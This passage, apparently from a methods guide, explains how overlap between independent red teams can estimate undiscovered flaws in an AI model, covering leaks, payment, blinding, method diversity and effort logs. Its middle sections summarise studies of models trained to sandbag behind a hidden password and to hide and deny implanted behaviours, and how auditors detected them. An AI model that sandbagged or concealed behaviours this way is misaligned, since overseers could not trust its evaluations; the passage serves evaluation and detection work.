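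Leaks also spoil the comparison that a third team makes possible. Suppose A and B work independently, but both pass some findings to C. A and B will then overlap less than expected by chance among the flaws on C's list, but will still be independent among the flaws C missed. The usual analysis of three lists assumes that this difference, called a three-way interaction, is zero. When Jones and colleagues simulated this situation with a true total of 200,000, the usual model estimated 173,800.

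*Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* reports an example of negative dependence. Breast cancer cases discussed at medical team meetings and cases found by screening overlapped less than independence would predict, with an odds ratio of 0.52, and the two lists gave an estimate of 958 cases. Merging them into one list and comparing it with a third gave 803. A red-team organiser who finds out that A and B have been in contact can do the same if there is a team C. With the three-team figures used earlier, A and B together found 42 flaws and C found 32, of which 14 were also in the merged set, giving an estimate of 96. The organiser then has the information of two teams after paying for three, and still has to assume that the merged team and C are independent.

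### How payment links the teams

Teams that never speak can still affect each other through the way organisers pay them. If only the first team to report a flaw is paid, B may guess that A has already reported the obvious ones and not bother to write them up. If B leaves out six of the 12 shared flaws, its total falls from 24 to 18, the overlap falls to six, and the estimate rises from 60 to 90. Promptly replying "duplicate, no payment" makes this worse, because B then learns which flaws A has already found. In public competitions, entrants can copy successful attempts, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

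Paying a bonus for one kind of flaw lowers the estimate. Suppose 20 of the 60 flaws concern privacy and the organisers pay double for those, so both teams concentrate on them. Team A finds 18 of the 20 privacy flaws and 12 of the other 40, and team B finds 16 and 8. The totals are 30 and 24, as before. Even if the teams search independently within each kind, they will share on average about 14.4 privacy flaws and 2.4 others. That overlap of 16.8 gives an estimate of about 43 flaws, when the model has 60.

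These illustrative figures suggest some rules for payment. Organisers can pay a fixed fee for agreed hours, or the same amount for every valid flaw no matter who else found it, and they should announce no payments until both lists are closed. Paying per flaw also gives teams a reason to split one weakness into several reports, so the written definition of a flaw should determine what teams earn as well as what organisers count.

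### What censuses do to keep two counts apart

Census agencies have the longest experience of running a second count that is kept separate from the first. After the census, interviewers visit a sample of areas again, and clerks match the people they find to the census records. Kennel's *2020 Post-Enumeration Survey Overview*, a US Census Bureau presentation, dates the first American survey of this kind to 1950 and the first attempt to estimate the population from the overlap to 1980.

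The UN Statistics Division's *Post Enumeration Surveys* (2010), a manual for national statistical offices, explains how to keep the survey independent of the census. The survey should have different planners and managers from the census. Interviewers should work in areas they did not cover during the census and should not know the census results for those areas. Supervisors should collect all census forms from an area before the survey interviewers arrive. In 2006, Australia also kept its census staff from knowing which areas would be surveyed, because they might have taken extra care there. For the same reason, a red-team organiser shouldn't tell team A which topics team B will also cover.

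Falentina reports in *The Post Enumeration Survey of the 2010 Census, an Experience of Indonesia* that Indonesia followed similar rules in 2010. The statistics office rehearsed the survey twice in 2009 and used the rehearsals to plan how documents would move between the census and the survey without anyone seeing the wrong ones. It also wanted its best census interviewers to work on the survey, and it could use them by sending them to new areas. Red-team organisers can't do the same because there is only one model, and a tester who has worked on it for team A already knows too much to work for team B.

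Even so, the UN manual says that full theoretical independence is impossible to maintain. Its account of the Australian survey distinguishes operational independence, where neither count influences the other, from population independence, where people missed by one count are not especially likely to be missed by the other. Separate staff and secrecy help only with operational independence. The Census Bureau's *Quality in a Census Part 5* gives the example of people who are reluctant to answer the census and may be just as reluctant to answer the survey. Bell's estimates for men in 1990 show this failure of population independence in the data.

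Separate estimates for groups of similar people reduce the problem. They would also correct the total in the privacy example, giving 20 privacy flaws and 40 others, or 60 in all. But they need far more data than most red-team exercises produce. An overlap of two or three flaws in one group is too small to rely on.

Keeping the teams separate is expensive. According to Kennel, the 1950 survey cost 20 times as much per unit as the census. The Census Bureau can afford such surveys because it revisits only a sample, which in 2020 was about 180,000 homes in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. A red-team organiser could also save money by having the second team cover only a few topics, but the estimate would then apply only to those topics.

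The second count lets the bureau find errors that cancel out in the total. In 2010 the census figure was within 36,000 of the survey's estimate of about 300.7 million people, yet the census had missed about 16 million people. About 10 million wrong entries, most of them duplicates, and 6 million entirely imputed records offset those omissions.

### A blinded exercise on AI models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes an exercise that had to keep two teams apart for a different purpose. It examined whether testers can detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its capabilities. A red team of three or four people prepared five models for the final game. Two performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a hidden password or trigger. The other three were harmless but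 had odd habits or an unusual build to confuse the testers. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models.

The blue team did not know which models were sandbagging or how the red team had trained them, and the rules barred it from working out which public models they came from. A referee enforced these limits and judged the answers. Members had to disclose anything they believed they shouldn't have seen. Before the final game, the teams played a trial game with five other models, partly to look for gaps in the information barriers.

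The blue team's time was fixed too, at 40 person-hours for the trial, 160 for the first phase of the final game and 80 for the second, when it could also train the models. Preparation before the models arrived did not count toward these hours. Both phases of the final game used the same five models, and the blue team learned its results after the trial but not between the phases. It classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second.

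Most of these arrangements would suit an overlap exercise. The trial is especially important, because organisers cannot undo a leak, and a rehearsal on the real target would teach the teams about it before the exercise. A member of the red team drafted the rules of the game, which would suit an overlap exercise less well because its rules determine what counts as a shared flaw. Someone outside both teams should write them.

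The game also had only one blue team, so it cannot show how much two blinded teams would have overlapped. Taylor and colleagues explain that they could not calculate detection rates from ten models and a single team, and that repetitions are "not compatible with being blinded". The same people cannot play again once they know the answers. Repeating an overlap exercise therefore requires new teams, a new target or both.

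### Do separate testers work independently?

Software researchers have reached different answers about whether inspectors who look for faults in the same document produce independent results. One analysis simulated a capture-recapture series from a large body of data from an earlier experiment, looked for correlation within the series, and found no evidence that the inspectors' results depended on each other.

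Alpizar-Jara, Infante and Martins were more doubtful in *Inspecções de software usando modelos de captura-recaptura na estimação de falhas*. They went back to a Swedish experiment in which 27 students inspected a taxi-management system and together found 33 of its 37 known faults. Their software often selected models in which the chance of finding a fault changes after someone first finds it. Biologists use such models for animals that learn to like or avoid traps. In software inspections, the chance might change because inspectors alert each other to faults, so Alpizar-Jara and colleagues treat a good fit as a warning that the inspectors may not be independent.

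Briand and colleagues had already rejected these models for inspections, because the results depend on the order of the inspectors, who have no natural order. The Portuguese results give them some support. With all 27 inspectors in their published order, the estimate was 47 faults, with a range of 33 to 75. When inspectors and faults were sorted by number of detections, in either direction, the estimate was 33. Across all the groupings, estimates ranged from 23 to 47. A good fit under one arrangement is therefore weak evidence that inspectors influenced each other.

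Another analysis measured dependence directly in published inspection data, using the coefficient of covariation. For two teams, this is

N × m / (a × b) − 1

where N is the true number of flaws, *a* and *b* are the teams' counts and *m* is the overlap. It is zero when the teams are independent and positive when they share more flaws than independence would predict. Most of the data sets had values other than zero, and the further they were from zero, the worse the capture-recapture estimates tended to be.

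This finding is weaker evidence against inspectors being independent than it seems. Chance alone will make the coefficient differ from zero in almost any small sample. The coefficient also rises when some faults are easier to spot than others, even if the inspectors work separately. For two inspectors, its link with estimation error is a matter of arithmetic, since a coefficient of 0.6 means that the true total is 1.6 times the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

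The coefficient can't be used to check A and B either, because calculating it requires the true total. Using the estimate of 60 instead gives exactly zero, as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate does for any two lists.

The three analyses differ partly because they address different questions. Looking for correlation in a simulated series can miss a weak link, while the coefficient reflects differences between faults as well as links between people. Blinding can only limit contact between the teams, and doesn't remove the influence of any training, tools and reading they already shared.

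Suppose that published techniques expose some of the model's flaws, and that A found 15 of these and B found 12, with 9 in common. The estimated number of flaws in this group is 20. A and B also found 15 and 12 of the other flaws but have only 3 in common, which gives an estimate of 60. The total is then 80, whereas pooling the two groups would give 60, even though the teams never communicated. Organisers can ask each team, before it starts, for a sealed list of the tools it plans to use, the write-ups it has read and any related models it has tested. The lists won't make the teams independent, but they let the organisers check afterwards whether the overlap is concentrated in flaws that shared knowledge exposes. Organisers can also respond to shared knowledge by choosing teams with different methods, but that has problems of its own.

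### A protocol for blinding

One coordinator, who belongs to neither team and doesn't judge whether findings match, should control everything that passes between the teams and the developer. Before the exercise starts, the coordinator sets up the following.

- Each team has its own accounts, storage and reporting channel. If the target can remember earlier conversations or learn from them, the developer turns that feature off, because otherwise A's work could change what B sees.
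- The coordinator answers questions in writing. An answer about the rules goes to both teams in the same words, and nobody answers questions about what has already turned up.
- The developer's engineers don't read reports until both lists are closed, except in an emergency. An engineer who has seen A's findings may drop hints to B without meaning to.
- Testers agree not to publish or discuss their findings until the coordinator announces that both teams have finished.
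- The teams rehearse the whole procedure on a different model.

Starting both teams at the same time leaves less opportunity for leaks. Census offices have to do the second count soon after the first because people move house. A frozen model doesn't change, but if team B started months after team A, A's results would have had months to spread.

#### The exposure register

Some information will leak between teams anyway. Jones and colleagues advise researchers whose lists refer people to each other to record where each referral came from and when people appeared on each list, so that they can remove the likely referrals before the analysis. Similarly, whenever a tester in a red-team exercise learns something about the other team's work, the coordinator can record the time, the source, the tester and every flaw mentioned, including those the tester's team had already found.

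That last detail affects the estimate. Take the leak of ten of A's findings, after which B has 30 flaws and the overlap is 18. If the organisers cross the ten flaws off B's list only, B has 20, the overlap is 8, and the estimate is 30 × 20 / 8 = 75. The correct method is to take all ten off both lists, make the estimate and add them back at the end as known flaws:

20 × 20 / 8 + 10 = 60

If the register contained only the six flaws that were new to B, the same method would give 24 × 24 / 12 + 6 = 54. This is too low because the method would remove only flaws that B missed, which would make B look better at finding the rest than it is.

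A leaked technique is harder to deal with because nobody can list the flaws it helped B find. The organisers can use only the findings that B reported before the leak. If B had reported 16 by then and A had also found 8 of them, the estimate would be 30 × 16 / 8 = 60. This estimate is less precise because the counts are smaller, but the leak has not affected it.

#### Flaws that cannot wait

A team may find a weakness that could seriously hurt people already using the product. The exercise's rules should define such emergencies, with examples, and require the team to tell the coordinator at once. The coordinator passes the report to a named person at the developer, who can act on it before the exercise ends.

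If the teams are testing a separate frozen copy, the developer can repair the public product without changing the copy. B can then continue without learning of the flaw, provided the developer doesn't reveal it when announcing the repair. The organisers should tell B about the flaw only if B's testers are in danger or could cause harm by continuing, and they should record the disclosure in the register.

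Sometimes the developer has to change the target, for example because the teams are working on the live system. Both teams should get the new version at the same time. B can infer from even a bare notice of the change that A has found something serious. The organisers can avoid this by scheduling regular maintenance breaks from the start and taking them whether or not there is anything to repair.

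#### Findings after a repair

Repairing flaws during the exercise can distort the estimate as much as a leak, and the same correction works. In the earlier example, repairing 15 of A's flaws raised the estimate to 90. Removing those 15 from A's count leaves A with 15 flaws, B with 18 and an overlap of 6, so the estimate for the repaired model is 15 × 18 / 6 = 45. Adding the 15 back gives 60 for the original model.

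A repair can remove more than the intended flaw, or create a new one. The organisers should therefore rerun every earlier finding on the repaired version and treat any that no longer work as repaired too. They should also rerun later findings on the old version and exclude from the comparison any that work only on the repaired one, though these still go to the developer. Australia's census office similarly handled forms that arrived after the survey interviews had begun separately in its estimate. If a repair changes much of the model's behaviour, it is cleaner to compare only what the teams found before it.

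### What the teams lose by not talking

Blinding makes the teams do some work twice. Twelve of B's 24 flaws were already on A's list. Had B known this and put the same effort into new flaws, the two teams might have found up to 54 flaws instead of 42. The real loss is probably smaller, because the flaws that both teams find tend to be the easier ones, but there is certainly some loss. B also can't build on A's discoveries. If A notices that the model behaves differently in long conversations, B may never think of trying them, and flaws that would take both teams' ideas to find will stay undiscovered. The developer has to leave known flaws in the test copy until the slower team has finished. Taylor and colleagues also found it difficult to synchronise deadlines and divide work between their teams.

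Organisers can recover part of the loss by letting the teams work together once the coordinator has closed both lists. Taylor and colleagues did this after their game. The red and blue teams jointly tried methods the blue team had not used, and some looked promising, but the paper warned that success when the answers were already known was not strong evidence that the blue team could have won. In an overlap exercise, flaws found in a joint session belong in the developer's repair list but not in the overlap calculation. Whether the estimate is worth the delay depends on what the developer would do differently with it.

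## Should the teams use the same methods or different ones?

Blinded teams can still find the same flaws if they use the same method. If both test the model by hand, through ordinary conversation, each will find many of the flaws that come up in conversation and few of those that appear once in thousands of automated attempts.

The effect on the estimate follows from the capture probabilities. Number the flaws from 1 to N, and let a_i be the chance that team A finds flaw i and b_i the chance that team B does. On average A finds N × mean(a) flaws and B finds N × mean(b). If the teams have no contact, both find flaw i with probability a_i × b_i, so they share N × mean(a × b) flaws on average. Putting these into the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives

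estimate ≈ N × mean(a) × mean(b) / mean(a × b)

The denominator, mean(a × b), equals mean(a) × mean(b) plus the covariance of a and b. If the covariance is zero, the estimate is about right. If the flaws that A finds easily tend to be the ones that B finds easily, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. If A's easy flaws tend to be B's hard ones, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high.

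Suppose a model has 60 flaws, 30 that usually come up in conversation and 30 that usually need automated search. Team A works by conversation and finds 75 per cent of the first kind and 25 per cent of the second, so it reports 30 flaws. Team B reports 24 flaws in each row of the table, but the split between the two kinds changes from row to row.

| B's method | B finds, conversational flaws | B finds, other flaws | Shared with A | Really missed by both | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
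|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 60% | 20% | 15 | 21 | 48 | 9 |
| Equally good at both kinds | 40% | 40% | 12 | 18 | 60 | 18 |
| Automated search | 20% | 60% | 9 | 15 | 80 | 35 |

The estimate falls as the number of missed flaws rises, because the covariance adds the same amount to the flaws that both teams find as to the flaws that both miss. Two conversational teams therefore miss the most flaws and give their organiser the most reassuring figure. The covariance should be as far below zero as possible if the organiser only wants to find flaws, and zero if the organiser wants a good estimate.

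### Lessons from writing the same program twice

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately and running the versions side by side. If each version failed on one input in a thousand and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. Knight and Leveson (1985) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They concluded that engineers must use the approach with care and include dependent errors in any analysis of its reliability.

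*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how separately written programs can have dependent failures. Its model gives every input an intensity, which is roughly the chance that a program written for the task will fail on it. Suppose one input in ten is hard, with an intensity of 0.1, and the others never cause a failure. Each program fails on 1 per cent of inputs, so independence predicts that two programs fail together on 0.01 per cent. They actually fail together on 0.1 per cent, ten times as often. Likewise, if some flaws are easier to find than others, two red teams using the same method will find the same flaws more often than independence predicts, even if they work separately.

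In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods, which engineers call forced diversity. They showed that such methods make simultaneous failure less likely. Each method has its own list of hard inputs, and the chance of a joint failure is the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance between the lists. If what is hard for one method is easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood reached the same result for hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, since identical components tend to fail under the same harsh conditions. He described doing better than independence only as a theoretical possibility.

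*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* says the covariance is probably not negative, but that even then the worst case is Eckhardt and Lee's result for versions that all come from one method. By the same reasoning, a mixed pair of red teams cannot, on average, understate the total by a larger percentage than the worse of the two same-method pairs would. An organiser can rely on this without knowing which flaws suit which method. There is no matching limit on overstatement, since two methods that are good at finding entirely different flaws can produce an overlap near zero and an arbitrarily high estimate.

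How much a given pair of methods will change the covariance has to be measured. *Modeling software design diversity*, a survey by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), reported that engineers accepted that diverse versions improved reliability but had not agreed on how much.

### Readers with assigned perspectives

Software inspection has a form of forced diversity called perspective-based reading, in which each inspector examines a document from the standpoint of someone who will use it, such as a customer, a designer or a tester. El Emam and Laitenberger cite two studies that evaluated capture-recapture with such readers, and they list reading technique, along with experience and education, as a reason inspectors differ in ability.

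The usual statistical models assume that an inspector's ability applies equally to every defect. El Emam and Laitenberger describe four such models, which cover the combinations of equally or unequally hard defects and equally or unequally able inspectors. A uniform difference in ability would not change the estimate. If team B were half as good at everything, it would report 12 flaws and share 6 with A, and 30 × 12 / 6 is still 60. But a reader with an assigned perspective is better at finding some defects and worse at finding others, which none of the four models allows for. The 48 cases in their simulation varied how hard the defects were, how many were hard and how able the inspectors were, so they do not cover assigned perspectives either.

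Suppose a document has 60 defects, of which 20 are easiest to see as a customer, 20 as a designer and 20 as a tester. Each inspector finds 70 per cent of the 20 that suit the assigned perspective and 25 per cent of the other 40, or 24 defects in all. If every inspector reads as a customer, any two of them share about 12.3 defects on average, and the estimated total is about 47, which is 22 per cent too low. If they take different perspectives, any two share about 8.3, and the estimated total is about 70, which is 16 per cent too high. Three inspectors with different perspectives would together find about 50 of the 60 defects, against 43 for three who all read as customers.

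### Measuring the covariance with repeated runs

A human team tests a given model once, so we can observe whether it found a particular flaw but not its capture probability for that flaw. An automated agent can start from scratch as often as the organiser likes, so its capture probability can be estimated from repeated runs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides data of this kind. Its 56 models are copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. They cover every combination of behaviour, two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

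An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The default agent could only chat with the model. A second agent could also read summaries of conversations produced by Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool in which an AI auditor expands short written instructions into long test conversations. With four models per behaviour, each agent had 64 runs per behaviour. The paper gives the results for two of the behaviours.

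| Hidden behaviour | Default agent | Agent with Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that could help a user harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |

The two behaviours can stand for two flaws, and two agents for two blinded teams. A default agent catches one flaw with probability 0.938 and the other with probability 0.266, a mean of 0.602. For two default agents, the product of the means is 0.362, and the mean of the products is (0.938² + 0.266²)/2, or 0.475. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.76, so the estimated number of flaws is about 24 per cent too low. If a default agent works with a Petri agent, the product of the means is 0.367 and the mean of the products is 0.356, so the estimate is about 3 per cent too high.

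Changing one agent's method removed nearly all of the error, but Sheshadri and colleagues picked these two behaviours because the agents differed so much on them. Two Petri agents would also give a good estimate for this pair, only 0.3 per cent low, because Petri agents found the two behaviours about equally often. Having similar capture probabilities across behaviours works as well as using different methods.

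The paper's overall success rates, 35.5 per cent for the default agent and 30.9 per cent for the Petri agent, allow a rough check on all 14 behaviours. The default agent's rate implies about 241 successes in its 768 runs on the other 12. Differences in success rate between behaviours lower the estimate, so the most favourable assumption is that all 12 were equally easy to find. Even then, two default agents would give an estimate 17 per cent too low.

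| Pair of agents | Error on the two chosen behaviours | Error on all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Default and default | 24% low | at least 17% low |
| Petri and Petri | 0.3% low | at least 14% low |
| Default and Petri | 3% high | 9% low, if their success on the other 12 is unrelated |

Two default agents probably underestimate the total by much more than 17 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the default agent reliably identified flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, which appear in ordinary replies. If it found each of these as often as it found the animal-welfare behaviour, two default agents would estimate at most 6.7 behaviours when there are 14. The error for the mixed pair is much less certain, because it depends on which of the other 12 behaviours each agent found. If the two agents tended to find the same ones, their estimate would be more than 9 per cent too low.

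#### What changes when the tools change

Giving teams different tools does not guarantee that they will use different methods. One of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues offered their agent let it prompt the model to continue raw text instead of answering a message. The agent never used this tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and overall the agents with the tool did no better than the default. An organiser who assigns a method to a human team needs some way to check that the team has used it.

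A tool can also replace work a team would otherwise have done. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as default agents, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. This helps explain why they missed the animal-welfare behaviour so often. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of the behaviours in the test.

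Tools that work in different ways may find the same flaws. In one set of models, the default agent identified a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words raised this to 14, and two tools that use a second model to write many varied prompts each raised it to 15. Two teams that each used a different one of these tools would usually both find the bias.

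Some flaws are hard for every tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, where no tool beat the default agent by more than 2.1 percentage points. This shared difficulty keeps the covariance positive whatever methods the organiser assigns. Weakly implanted behaviours would add to the shared difficulty. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that only 7 of the 13 AuditBench models it screened cleanly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their models showed the intended behaviour more strongly than the untrained model.

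#### Are repeated runs a fair substitute for teams?

Repeated runs are completely blind to each other and, unlike games with human players, don't need new people each time. But every run uses the same AI model with the same knowledge and instructions, while two groups of people would differ more. The errors for same-method pairs are therefore probably larger than they would be for two human teams using the same method.

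The data also simplify the task. Each AuditBench model has one hidden behaviour, whereas a red team looks for many flaws, and the more time it gives to one, the less it has for the others. The calculation also averages across the four models for each behaviour. If an agent found a behaviour easily in one model and rarely in another, treating each model's case as a separate flaw would lower the same-method estimates further.

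Organisers who use automated agents should not count ten runs of one agent as ten teams. All ten runs use the same method, so a flaw that the method rarely finds will be missing from nearly all of their lists. Repeated runs are more useful before the exercise. An organiser could run an agent many times with each candidate method on a practice model with planted flaws, calculate the covariance for each pair of methods, and avoid the pairs whose covariance is furthest from zero. This assumes that people using a method will easily find the same flaws as an agent using it, which nobody seems to have checked.

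### How to assign the methods

Most organisers let each team choose its own methods. This lets teams do what they do best, which helps them find flaws, but they may all choose similar methods. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) observe in *STAR*, a study from Google DeepMind and Google, that open-ended instructions are meant to encourage wide exploration but can produce clusters of near-identical attacks, because testers return to the easy weaknesses. Adding testers costs money and may only enlarge the same clusters. In an overlap estimate, free choice of methods tends to produce a positive covariance of unknown size.

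#### Structured instructions

STAR was an early effort to steer human testers more closely. For every attempt, a program filled in a template with random values for up to five settings: the rule to get the model to break, how hostile to be, what kind of use to imitate, a topic that the tester chose before starting and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target. The 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations this way in January 2024.

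Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of these conversations, and of two earlier exercises, into 20 groups by subject. The three largest groups held 56 per cent of STAR's conversations, compared with 52 per cent for an earlier Anthropic exercise and 43 per cent for one held at DEF CON. These counts suggest a more limited conclusion than the one Weidinger and colleagues drew from a map of the results, which was that STAR's conversations covered the ground well and clustered little. STAR's largest groups were about gender stereotypes, racism and medical topics, which the instructions had told testers to explore. Structured instructions therefore determine where testers look, and the exercise covers only as much as the list used to write them.

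Later tools gave such instructions to AI auditors instead of people. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 after trying 111 written instructions on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now has more than 170, according to its documentation, and users can select them by subject tag. An organiser can use a list like this to keep a team to its assignment. But if two teams run the full standard list, they will have the same blind spots.

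#### One method per team

The organiser could instead tell team A to work by conversation and team B to use automated search. This guarantees that the methods differ, which free choice does not, and it will usually find more flaws. It also makes the result hard to interpret. If A reports more flaws than B, A may be the better team or conversation may be the better method. If the two lists have few flaws in common, the model may have many flaws, or the two methods may suit different ones. In the first table of this section, the same 60 flaws gave an estimate of 80 because the methods suited different flaws.

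#### A crossed design

In a crossed design, at least two teams use each method. In the simplest version, two teams each use the same two methods. The teams label each finding with the method or methods that produced it. Suppose team A finds 20 flaws by conversation and 16 by automated search, including 6 found by both methods, for its usual total of 30. Team B finds 15 by conversation and 12 by automated search, including 3 found by both, for a total of 24. As before, the two teams' full lists share 12 flaws.

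| A's method | B's method | A's flaws | B's flaws | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Conversation | 20 | 15 | 6 | 50 |
| Search | Search | 16 | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| Conversation | Search | 20 | 12 | 3 | 80 |
| Search | Conversation | 16 | 15 | 3 | 80 |

The organiser can now separate the effect of the team from the effect of the method. Team A finds a third more than team B with either method, and both teams find a quarter more with conversation than with search. If each team had used only one method, the organiser would have only the third row and couldn't tell how much of the gap between 20 and 12 was due to the team.

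Teams using the same method find more of the same flaws than teams using different ones, so each method finds some flaws more easily than the other does. The estimates of 48 and 50 are therefore probably too low. The 80 may be too high, and the 60 from the full lists falls in between. The true total could still be above 80, because if some flaws are hard for both methods to find, all four estimates will be too low and the table will not show this. The overlaps are also so small that one more shared flaw in the third row would lower its estimate from 80 to 60. A real exercise would need far more findings before a difference like this meant much.

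Crossing requires both teams to be competent in both methods, and a team that has found a flaw by conversation will remember it when it turns to search. Each team can avoid this carry-over by giving the two methods to different members who don't share findings until the end. If the same members use both methods, the organiser can have the teams use them in opposite orders and report a flaw again if they also find it with the second method, though that only reduces the problem.

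STAR included a different kind of crossed comparison. Members of a demographic group made half of the attempts aimed at that group, and outsiders with the same kind of instructions made the other half. Weidinger and colleagues could therefore separate the effect of the tester from the effect of the task. An overlap exercise could do the same for specialist knowledge, for instance by giving medical topics to both doctors and non-doctors.

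### Dividing the territory

Organisers often assign the teams different subjects, such as privacy for one and medical advice for the other, to avoid paying twice for the same discovery. This is an efficient way to find flaws. Suppose there are 60 flaws, with 30 in each half of the subjects, and each team could find 40 per cent of all the flaws by searching everywhere or 80 per cent of those in one half by searching only there. If both teams search everywhere, they report 24 flaws each, with about 10 in common, and find about 38 different flaws. If each team searches only its own half, they still report 24 each but find 48 different flaws, with none in common.

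The teams find ten more flaws in the divided exercise, but it gives no information about how many are left, because the overlap would be zero whether each half contained 30 flaws or 300. Chapman's correction would give an estimate of 624, which is entirely a result of how the organiser divided the work. B has no chance of finding any flaw that A can find, so the covariance is as low as the teams' success rates allow.

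Using different methods can unintentionally limit teams to different kinds of flaws. An automated tool whose instructions are all about sabotage will not find a flaw in medical advice, however long it runs. Before assigning a method, the organiser should check whether it could find each kind of flaw listed in the written rules. If it cannot find one kind, the organiser can broaden the method or leave that kind out of the estimate.

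A compromise is to have both teams search one common area and divide up the rest to avoid duplicating work. If the common area holds 20 flaws and each team finds 10 of them, they will share about 5, and the formula gives 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. The estimate applies only to the common area. Extending it to the other areas would be more reasonable if the common area were chosen at random from the list of subjects, instead of because it seems most important.

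## What must be recorded about effort and attempts?

Two teams that search the same area may find few flaws in common either because the model has many flaws or because the teams did little work. Suppose each hour of work gives a team the same chance of finding a given flaw. A team that finds 40 per cent of the flaws in 100 hours then finds 1 − 0.6^(50/100), or about 23 per cent, in 50 hours. If A and B had both stopped at half time, A would have found about 17.6 flaws on average and B 13.5, with about 4 in common. The share of the combined list that both teams found would drop from 29 to 15 per cent, although the model is the same.

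The Lincoln-Petersen formula allows for this, because A's and B's own counts fall too, and it still gives about 60. But the estimate now depends on only four shared flaws. One more would lower it to 48, and one fewer would raise it to 79. The formula also stops allowing for effort if some flaws are harder to find than others. For example, if 30 of the 60 flaws are easy to find and 30 are hard, two teams that work alike might each find 75 per cent of the easy flaws and 25 per cent of the hard ones in 100 hours.

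| Hours per team | Flaws each team finds | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.0 | 8.0 | 45 |
| 100 | 30.0 | 18.8 | 48 |
| 200 | 41.3 | 32.1 | 53 |
| 400 | 50.4 | 43.8 | 58 |

The estimate is too low in every row, and it rises as the teams move from the easy flaws to the hard ones. A developer who ran a 50-hour exercise on one model and a 400-hour exercise on another would conclude that the second had nearly 30 per cent more flaws, although both have 60. If the teams record the time of each finding, the organisers can recalculate the estimate after each quarter of the exercise. A clear rise suggests that the final estimate is still too low, though with overlaps as small as A and B's, a single flaw can create an apparent trend.

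### What to count as effort

Organisers can measure effort in several units, and each of them hides something.

| Unit | Useful for | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | Comparing people who use similar tools | Skill, preparation before the clock starts, programs that run overnight |
| Attempts | Calculating success rates | The difference between a ten-second message and a two-hour conversation |
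| Tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) | Comparing automated attackers | Human thought, which uses none |
| Money | Deciding whether more testing is worth paying for | Changes in wages and model prices, and the work of unpaid volunteers |

The choice of unit for effort can reverse a comparison between teams. Suppose team A makes 2,000 attempts by hand in 100 hours and finds 30 flaws, while team B spends 60 hours on a program that makes 40,000 attempts and finds 24. B finds more flaws per hour (0.4 against 0.3), but A finds more per thousand attempts (15 against 0.6). Both rates are correct, and an organiser who records all four units doesn't have to decide beforehand which one matters.

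The UK AI Security Institute has used expert hours to measure how hard a model's safeguards are to break. This measure is easy to understand, but it depends mostly on the flaws that are easiest to find. If a team has a 40 per cent chance of finding each of 60 flaws in 100 hours, it finds its first flaw after about 3.3 hours on average. A model with a single flaw that is found at 60 times the rate would have the same average. Single timings also vary widely. If a break takes 10 hours on average and the chance of success is the same in every hour, one team in ten succeeds within about an hour and one in ten needs more than 23. If a team gives up after 20 hours, the organisers should record "more than 20 hours", because leaving that team out would make the model look easier to break than it is.

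### The attempt log

An attempt log lists every try by every team, including failures. Before the exercise, the organisers need to define an attempt, for instance as one conversation from a fresh start to its end, with each rerun counting as a new attempt. Each log entry has nine fields.

| Field | What goes in it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of the attempt, from one clock | Hours worked, order of discovery, what a team had found before a leak |
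| Team and person | A code for each person, or for each run of an automated agent | Separating a team's effort from that of one busy member |
| Method | The assigned method, the tools, and any earlier attempt that this one continues | Checking that teams kept to their methods |
| Target behaviour | The item on the written list that the tester was aiming at | Finding the subjects that a team never tried |
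| Model version | The frozen target's label, system prompt, filters and degree of randomness | Detecting a change in the target |
| Full exchange | Every message in both directions, including tool use and blocked replies | Judging the attempt again under a better rule |
| Judge's verdict | Success, failure, unresolved or not yet judged, with the flaw's code after matching | Counting flaws and repeat sightings |
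| Tokens | How many the target and any attacking model used | The cost of automated work |
| Reason for stopping | Success, gave up, out of time or technical fault | Telling a real failure from an interrupted one |

If all teams reach the model through the same software, that software can fill in most of the fields. Testers then need to enter only the method, the target behaviour and their reason for stopping. People who write up their attempts from memory at the end of the day are likely to leave out the dull failures.

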